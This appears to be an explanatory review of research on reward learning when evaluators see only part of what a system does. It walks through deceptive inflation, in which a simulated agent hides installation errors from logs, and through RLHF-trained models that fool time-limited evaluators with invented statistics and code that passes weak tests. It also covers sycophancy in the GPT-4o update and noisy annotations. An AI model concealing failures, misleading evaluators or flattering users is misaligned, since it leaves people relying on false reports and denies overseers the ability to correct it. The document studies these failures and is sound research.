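In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed the general case in which evaluators see only part of what a system does. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation of each trajectory, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief that assigns a probability to every trajectory that could have produced it. The evaluator averages the rewards of these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the averages for different observations using the Bradley-Terry formula.

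The learner, however, assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If each situation always produces the same observation, a learner given unlimited comparisons learns the evaluator's averages instead of the true rewards. Training therefore maximises how good a trajectory looks to the evaluator (apparent reward) rather than how good it is by the evaluator's own standard (actual reward).

One of the examples is an AI agent that installs software by running commands on a user's computer. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can add a short instruction that discards any error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with an error message is worth −4. A failure with the message hidden is worth −6, because the user doesn't find out. After a hidden failure the log is empty, as it would be if the agent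 had not tried. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure values it at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2.

| What the agent does | Actual reward, on average | Apparent reward, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, leaving errors visible | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 2.4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 |

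Hiding errors has the highest apparent reward, although the actual reward is highest when the agent leaves them visible. With β = 1, an evaluator comparing a visible failure with a hidden one picks the hidden one 94% of the time, even though its actual reward is lower by 2. Hiding errors would stop benefiting the agent only if the evaluator suspected that more than two-thirds of empty logs hid a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated the equivalent threshold for their own version of the example, and in simulated training the agent's behaviour switched exactly at that threshold.

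A suspicion of 20% may be reasonable at the start of training, when the agent rarely hides anything. It becomes too low as the agent learns to hide errors, until every empty log conceals a failure. An evaluator who knew this would value an empty log at −6, and the apparent reward for hiding errors would fall to 0, matching the actual reward. Lang and colleagues show that the two averages are always equal if the evaluator knows precisely how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic.

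The paper calls what the agent learns here deceptive inflation. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent reward exceeds its actual reward, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent reward falls short. Either error is 0 if the difference goes the other way. An agent's behaviour shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference behaviour, if its average overestimation error and its average apparent reward are both higher. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything. Hiding errors rather than leaving them visible raises the overestimation error from 0 to 2.4 and the apparent reward from 1 to 2.4.

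An agent can also waste effort proving that it has done well. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and define it as behaviour with a lower underestimation error than the reference but a lower actual reward. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Suppose an installation always works and is worth 6, but leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which lowers the value to 5 because the detailed log is a nuisance to read. If the evaluator thinks that half of all empty logs come from working installations and half from agents that did nothing, which is worth 0, then an installation without detailed logging appears to be worth 3. Training therefore favours detailed logging, which reduces underestimation error from 3 to 0 but also reduces actual reward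 from 6 to 5.

More trust would not help, because the agent could produce an empty log by doing nothing. If the evaluator attributed more than five-sixths of empty logs to working installations, an empty log would look better than a detailed one. In the researchers' version, where installations sometimes fail, the agent learned to use detailed logging when the evaluator's trust was 10% and to skip the installation when it was 90%.

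Whenever limited observation leads training away from the best behaviour, at least one of these two failures must occur. For any behaviour,

average apparent reward − average actual reward = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

Suppose the best behaviour doesn't have the highest apparent reward, and training finds the one that does. The trained behaviour has higher apparent reward and lower actual reward than the best one, so the difference between apparent and actual reward is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so it can grow only if overestimation rises, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation falls, which is overjustification.

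### When modelling the evaluator's beliefs is enough

A learner that knows what evaluators believe can try to work backwards from apparent to actual reward. In the example of the hidden errors, let h be the value of a hidden failure and n the value of not trying. A learner that knows about the evaluator's 20% suspicion can write

0.2h + 0.8n = −1.2

The true values, h = −6 and n = 0, solve this equation, but so do h = 2 and n = −2. If the learner chose the second pair, hiding errors would seem to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 on average, and the agent would learn to hide them even though the learner's model of the evaluator was perfect. More comparisons of the same logs would not help the learner tell which pair is correct.

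Suppose some of the empty logs come from old computers, where the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 60% likely. These logs have an apparent value of −3.6, which gives a second equation, 0.6h + 0.4n = −3.6. The only solution to both equations is h = −6 and n = 0.

Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the reward of every trajectory, up to a constant added to all of them, if and only if every other possible change to the rewards would change the evaluator's average for at least one observation. They call whatever remains undetermined the ambiguity. A trajectory's reward must also be a sum of rewards for the situations in it, which excludes some changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is enough to remove the ambiguity in their example of detailed logging, but not in their example of hidden errors, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent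 suppressed error messages. The comparisons therefore can't rule out an enormous reward for succeeding with messages suppressed.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated cases. A learner that ignored the evaluator's limited view never found the best behaviour, while one that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. In one of those three, some ambiguity remained, and they attributed that success to luck. They also constructed a case in which a reward that fits all the comparisons leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would.

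When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But getting the belief model nearly right is hard. The researchers specified the beliefs of their simulated evaluators, whereas real evaluators differ in what they believe, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

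### Judging language-model answers in limited time

Evaluators may see the whole answer and still be unable to tell whether it is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. The evaluators did not know which were which.

In the question-answering task, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to judge the answer. To read the whole passage in that time, they would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes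 to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question about a passage. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

RLHF changed the evaluators' judgements a lot but barely changed how often the models were correct. For question answering, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers.

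| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators judging the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the result.

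Inattention doesn't explain the results either. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs produced after the training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the post-training output, so the averages don't just reflect a few people who were easily misled.

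The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model might start by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests.

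An example shows why training on approval can have this effect. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, or 65% overall. If the wrong answers become persuasive enough to win approval 70% of the time, overall approval rises to 80% with no more correct answers than before. To reach 80% through accuracy alone, the model would have to get 80% of its answers right. The incentive to be correct also shrinks, because replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises its chance of approval by 20 percentage points instead of 50.

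In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) criticise these results. They examined the code and found that it cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the model. They used the language model GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The code gave the reward models no passage at all. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not recognise it, so the main thing training could improve was how persuasively the model wrote.

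Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model enough of the text. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. In a control run, they removed the text again and kept the other changes. Correctness stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. This result doesn't support their claim that the original finding was due entirely to the missing text.

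They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the faults were milder. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming.

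The same post includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that common training software also shortens long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The original paper mentions neither choice.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, but better evidence of how well evaluators catch wrong ones. The evaluators were experienced, worked for a bonus, and had the full passage or could run the program. They still approved between 48% and 70% of the wrong answers, whatever made the answers more persuasive.

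### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot users who rate an answer seldom check it, and the answer is addressed to them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI withdrew the update because this behaviour was unintended and raised safety concerns, including about mental health.

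The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the positive evaluations and the users' response more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

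The user trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because, like the new reward signal, it partly measured whether people liked the answers. A user who gets an enthusiastic reply to a rash plan to resign can rate the reply at once, but finds out only months later whether it was good advice. The rating therefore reflects apparent reward, because most of the actual reward comes later.

OpenAI is much less certain about what caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including the new use of ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. It believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes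 favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Neither statement describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. Users' ratings plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI has not shown that the model would have behaved well without them.

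### Experts, more time and help from AI

The usual proposals for better evaluation are to hire experts, allow more time, or have AI systems point out errors. The experiment by Wen and colleagues used evaluators who had relevant experience but were not the best available. It did not compare groups with different levels of skill or vary the time limits.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) carefully checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with the database queries that answer them. For each example, one researcher proposed a correction and another checked it independently, and they repeated this until the check passed. They found and corrected errors in 372 examples (62%). Only two corrections required a third person to resolve a disagreement. Because the procedure combined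 expertise, a second opinion and repeated checks, the results don't show how much each contributed.

An expert's judgement also has to influence the final decision. OpenAI's testers noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong, but the company gave more weight to ordinary users' approval. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

Extra time helps only if the evaluator has access to the evidence. In the question-answering experiment, the task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit but could not read the entire story, and the model itself was given none of it. Training on this reward still made wrong answers more convincing. When the evidence is available, evaluators without a time limit can be reliable enough for their judgments to serve as the standard for assessing other evaluators, as they did in both tasks, but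 Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for labelling training data at scale. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

An AI system can help an evaluator by writing a critique that lists possible errors in an answer, generating tests for a program, dividing a task into smaller parts, or debating another AI system. A good critique helps because checking an error that someone else has pointed out is easier than finding it.

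How much an AI system's critiques help evaluators depends on which errors the system finds. Suppose evaluators working alone approve 48 of 100 wrong programs, and critiques correctly identify a bug in 60 of the 100. If the critiques are as likely to catch the bugs that people miss as the ones they notice, about 29 of the 48 approved programs come with a valid warning, and evaluators who heed these warnings approve only 19. But if the critiques mostly catch obvious bugs, the 60 may include all 52 programs that evaluators would have rejected anyway. Then only eight of the 48 come with a warning, and evaluators still approve 40. A critic's overall success rate is therefore a poor measure of its value to evaluators, and researchers have to test it on errors that evaluators miss.

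Wen and colleagues point out that few studies have done so. Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on critiques is an exception. Wen and colleagues did not give their own evaluators any such help, so nobody knows how much it would have reduced the wrongful approvals.

Zhu and Kang recently measured AI-assisted checking, though for labels on mathematics problems rather than critiques of long answers. Other researchers had published a set of supposedly wrong answers. Zhu and Kang examined 20 by hand and found that eight were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a program and GPT-5 to compare these with the supposedly wrong ones. People inspected 100 of GPT-5's decisions, added the kinds of mistake they found to its instructions, and inspected a fresh sample. The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes. If GPT-5 were wrong 3% of the time, a sample with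 no mistakes would occur less than one time in twenty.

The process removed 16.4% of the answers. It suited the task well because answers to mathematics problems are short and definite. If the AI mistook a wrong answer for a right one, the researchers lost only one example from a large set, so the mistake mattered little. But when an evaluator relies on AI to approve a program, a single mistake of this kind can lead them to approve a faulty one.

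Lang and colleagues propose letting evaluators question the system about whatever they can't see. For this to work, the answers must reflect what the system has registered, in terms people understand, and researchers don't yet know how to ensure that. Wen and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the model's own account by using a probe, a small classifier that labels a model's answers based on the activity inside its network. Probes had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but this probe did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with RLHF.

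### Automatic checks and wrong reference answers

When questions have definite answers, developers can leave evaluators out of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so persuasive writing doesn't increase the reward. But someone has to supply the reference answers, and if one is wrong, the program rewards the wrong answer.

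Zhu and Kang studied this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics. The training method generates 16 answers to each problem and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 match the reference, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The four matching answers score about 1.7, which makes them more likely, and the other twelve score about −0.6, which makes them less likely. If the reference is wrong, training therefore makes four wrong answers more likely and any correct answers less likely.

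When every reference answer was wrong, the model scored 8.5 to 10% lower than when it was trained on clean data, depending on the benchmark. When 10% of the reference answers were wrong, the gap was 1.5%. The wrong answers came from the untrained model, so they often matched mistakes it already tended to make. The model earned a much higher average reward when trained on them than on clean data, but it learned less.

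The model probably learned nothing about mathematics from a dataset without a single right answer, though a loss of 10% may seem small, because rewarding it merely for presenting its answer in the required format worked just as well or better. When Zhu and Kang let each model make several attempts at every problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained one. With random numbers as reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8% below that of the untrained model.

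Earlier studies had concluded that wrong reference answers hardly harm this kind of training. Shao and colleagues reported accuracy within 5% of clean training on one benchmark, using a dataset of supposedly wrong answers. Zhu and Kang later checked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the answers were right, which had made the results look better.

Zhu and Kang tried five improved training algorithms, including some designed to correct for bad labels, on data with half the reference answers wrong. None did noticeably better than the standard method, and all did more than 3% worse than training on clean data. The corrections assume that errors are random and occur at a known rate, but human errors in real datasets are often systematic.

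Zhu and Kang measured the effect of such human errors in BIRD by training five language models on the original 600 examples and on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5 to 12% lower with the originals.

Checks can also be correct but incomplete. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program automatically earned a training reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and it predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator did. It also had the same weakness as the evaluators' checks, since a program could pass the easy tests and fail the rest. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

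## Whether annotators give the same answer twice

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that an annotator, an evaluator paid to label language-model answers, has a settled opinion. An annotator may lack one even after seeing everything relevant. The simplest test is to ask the same person the same question again, but few preference datasets allow this because developers rarely pay one person to judge the same item twice.

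Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for repeated and nearly repeated items. They conclude that many annotations may not express preferences at all.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. It contains no information about values, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
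- A constructed preference is one that the person puts together while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. It contains some information, but a different wording or context might have produced a different answer.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misreading the instructions. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, and fits the person's related opinions and actual choices.

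The idea of non-attitudes goes back to a 1964 study of public opinion, in which Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the correlation between their answers was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. Later survey research suggests that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

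Slovic described constructed preferences in 1995, drawing on experiments in which the form of a question changed the answer. People may choose A over B directly but give B the higher score when rating both on a scale. They also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts a more extreme case, in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

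Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all annotators' preferences are unstable. An annotator comparing a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one probably has a stable preference. The researchers expect less stability on questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

### Repeated scores in two datasets

In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then collected pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

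| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share inconsistent | Median annotator's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

For PluriHarms, the last two figures agree, as expected when nearly everyone scored the same seven pairs. For PRISM, they are far apart, probably because the median comes from a larger pool of PRISM pairs. An appendix describes such a pool, with 43,933 pairs and the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The average difference of 23.7 points, which the paper gives for all PRISM pairs, probably comes from that pool too. If only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by at least 59 points on average to produce that figure, which is hard to believe. The total and the median could also differ if a few very consistent annotators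 supplied most of the pairs, because each pair has equal weight in the total and each person has equal weight in the median, but that would not explain the average difference.

None of these figures measures how often people change their minds. The similarity test compared prompts but not answers, and someone who gives 80 to one answer and 40 to a different answer to the same question is not inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs counted as inconsistent had both the same prompt and the same answer.

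The PluriHarms total has a similar problem. The researchers judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words, while in the other four one request was more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. The appendix's counts imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator agreed with the researchers about which request was more harmful and scored it over 15 points higher.

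The clearest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

In one example of a non-attitude, an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In one of a constructed preference, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. In one of a measurement artifact, an annotator scored a chatbot response that only repeated the question at 47 one time and 1 another.

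The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 57% figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all annotations. Some greetings may also be counted more than once, since three scores for one greeting make three pairs.

The researchers classified the cases themselves, calling a case a non-attitude when they could not think of any preference that someone might have about the content. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in this category, along with seven of the eight factual cases and no others. They regard this pattern as support for their categories, but content type was one of the criteria they used to classify the cases.

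The annotator who scored the greeting may also have kept the same opinion but used the scale differently. A score of 50 could mean "nothing special" on one day, and 100 could mean "nothing wrong with it" on another. This matters because RLHF usually relies on choices between two answers. An annotator who scores everything 20 points higher on Tuesdays would still rank two answers in the same order on a Tuesday as on any other day. Unstable scores are therefore only indirect evidence of unstable choices.

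### Errors that lean in one direction

If annotators changed their scores at random, the changes would cancel out in a large enough group. The changes nearly cancelled out in one PluriHarms pair with equivalent wording, but not in another. The first pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. Between its two wordings, 22% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. The second pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and 24% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, including one who went from 100 to 0. The average was 79.6 for the wording that mentioned ignoring alarms and 64.7 for the wording that mentioned maximising power output.

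If the two reactor requests are equally dangerous, the 15-point gap is systematic error, and a reward model trained on the scores could learn to be more lenient towards one wording. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between the two requests.

Rewording the instructions seems to lower agreement less than rewording the item does. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study with ten annotators in which rephrased instructions lowered agreement by 0.07 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier study it cites found a drop from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

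Ghafouri and colleagues based their broadest claim about systematic error on an inconsistency ratio, which they calculated for each annotator. They divided the variance of an annotator's scores for all requests on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of equally large random sets of that person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the person scored requests on the same theme similarly. Annotators with ratios above the median gave scores 13.2 points lower on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

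The researchers then simulated a common arrangement in which five annotators judge each request and the majority decides whether it is harmful. Leaving out the annotators with high ratios changed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

Suppose the more consistent half of the annotators give a request 55 points on average, and the other half give it 42. The overall average is 48.5, below a threshold of 50, and recruiting more annotators in the same proportions would not change that.

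The weak point is the ratio, which doesn't involve anyone judging the same item twice. An annotator who gives 95 to every request that touches on privacy has a low ratio, while one who gives 10 to a question about where a chief executive went to college and 80 to a request for schoolchildren's records has a higher ratio but may be the better judge. The lower scores could therefore come from people who draw finer distinctions, and leaving them out would then introduce an error instead of removing one.

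The 18.6% is also uncertain. In an appendix, the researchers report that the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half of the annotators judged, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. They don't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. They also don't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is left out, which would show how much change to expect by chance.

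They also did not compare reward models trained with and without the suspect annotations, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve a model. In the robot experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, keeping only the comparisons with the most agreement made the results worse, so filtering may not help.

### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain the changing scores, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and because these inconsistencies vary with wording and content. The second point is more persuasive. Someone who clicks without reading would be as erratic about Goldman Sachs executives' degrees as about reactors, yet only 5% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points between two questions about such executives, compared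 with 24% for the reactor requests. Lapses in attention may still explain some of the 44 repeated scores, and the researchers suggest that the person who gave 47 to a repeated question had not read the answer.

Another objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable answers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers but assumed the same error rate everywhere, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can have a separate reliability for each annotator and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but they argue that a single scale of noise can't distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same, and that the two need different remedies.

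Suppose an annotator chooses answer A over answer B 75% of the time. This could be a weak preference, which is worth learning. It could also be the average of 95% under one wording and 55% under another, or the result of A usually appearing first. A model fitted only to the 75% figure assigns the same reward difference in every case. A richer model could separate these cases if the data varied the wording and order and recorded both. The objection is right about the mathematics, but researchers would still need to collect different data.

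### Asking for the same choice again

Direct evidence about choices is scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons in which one answer was "much better".

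Repeating a question once shows that answers are unstable but not why. Suppose one annotator has a weak preference on every pair and chooses the favoured answer 80% of the time. Their two choices on a pair then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose another annotator has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and no preference (a non-attitude) on the other 64%, where they choose at random. Their choices match with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × ½, which is also 0.68.

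A third round of answers would not help, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both cases. With four rounds, the figures would be 41% and 44%, but detecting so small a gap would take a great many comparisons, and people may remember their earlier answers. This is why Ghafouri and colleagues had to rely on the content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

Some judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and after a long delay they rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings stayed highly consistent, but agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect. Each annotator apparently had a settled idea of similarity that others did not share.

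Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that each of them has a stable opinion. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than either annotator's did with their own earlier scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5 to 8% of each annotator's work consist of repeated items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, a person who is consistent 80% of the time will often score anywhere from 70 to 90%, so 20 repeats are enough to identify people who answer at random but not to rank the others reliably.

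Repeats also miss any error that a person makes every time. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive", and so will one who is always misled by a confident tone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

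### How the annotator's state might affect answers

Annotators may also change their answers because the work has changed them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. If many annotators work for the same contractor, on the same shifts and with the same distressing material, their preferences could shift together. Agreement checks would not reveal the shift, because the annotators would still agree with one another.

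Let p₀ be the probability that unstrained annotators prefer the more validating of two answers, f the share of annotations that people make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the probability. The average in the data is then

p₀ + fδ

If p₀ is 50%, a fifth of the annotations are affected, and strain adds 15 percentage points, the average is 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. Training can magnify this difference. The standard method penalizes the language model's departure from its starting point, with a penalty of strength λ. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of producing the more validating answer by exp(0.12 / λ), which is about 3.3 when λ = 0.1.

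Averaging does not remove the shift fδ, even if annotators are affected independently of one another. When annotators share conditions, a large workforce also provides less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from annotators, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Only one of their five predictions, about how preferences change with exposure to distressing content, involves testing annotators directly, and that test requires records that only developers and contractors have.

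A proposed audit would give publicly available models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. A pilot would compare three versions of one model from successive stages of training. It could show that a stage of training made the model more validating, but not that the annotators' state caused the change. Giving annotators the same comparisons early and late in a shift would test their influence more directly.

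There is some evidence that timing matters for other kinds of labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within the same minute, and 0.33 lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The long gaps were concentrated in later batches, a pattern the researchers link to pressure from the academic calendar. Time, workload and batch changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered agreement.

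### Agreement rates and flagged labels

In most datasets, no annotator judges the same item twice, so researchers judge the data's quality by how often different annotators agree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written by AI systems. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another close to 80% of the time, above the range of 60 to 75% given for comparison. Language models acting as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean they judge well or share the same biases.

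The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its labels, but that is too low for a model that predicts the majority's choice. Assuming every comparison had a winner, a single expert matched the majority vote of three experts, themselves included, about 86% of the time.

Agreement rates can be converted into error rates under the strong assumption that each pair has one right answer and annotators miss it independently with the same probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 60% implies an error rate of about 28%, 71.4% implies 17%, and 80% implies 11%. The formula counts real differences in values as errors and shared mistakes as correct answers.

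*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions strongly suggest a different one. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%. If 39% of the labels were random mistakes, two annotators would agree only about 52% of the time, barely more than by chance. HH-RLHF could be that much worse than the datasets behind the agreement figures, but Pan and colleagues' method suggests another explanation.

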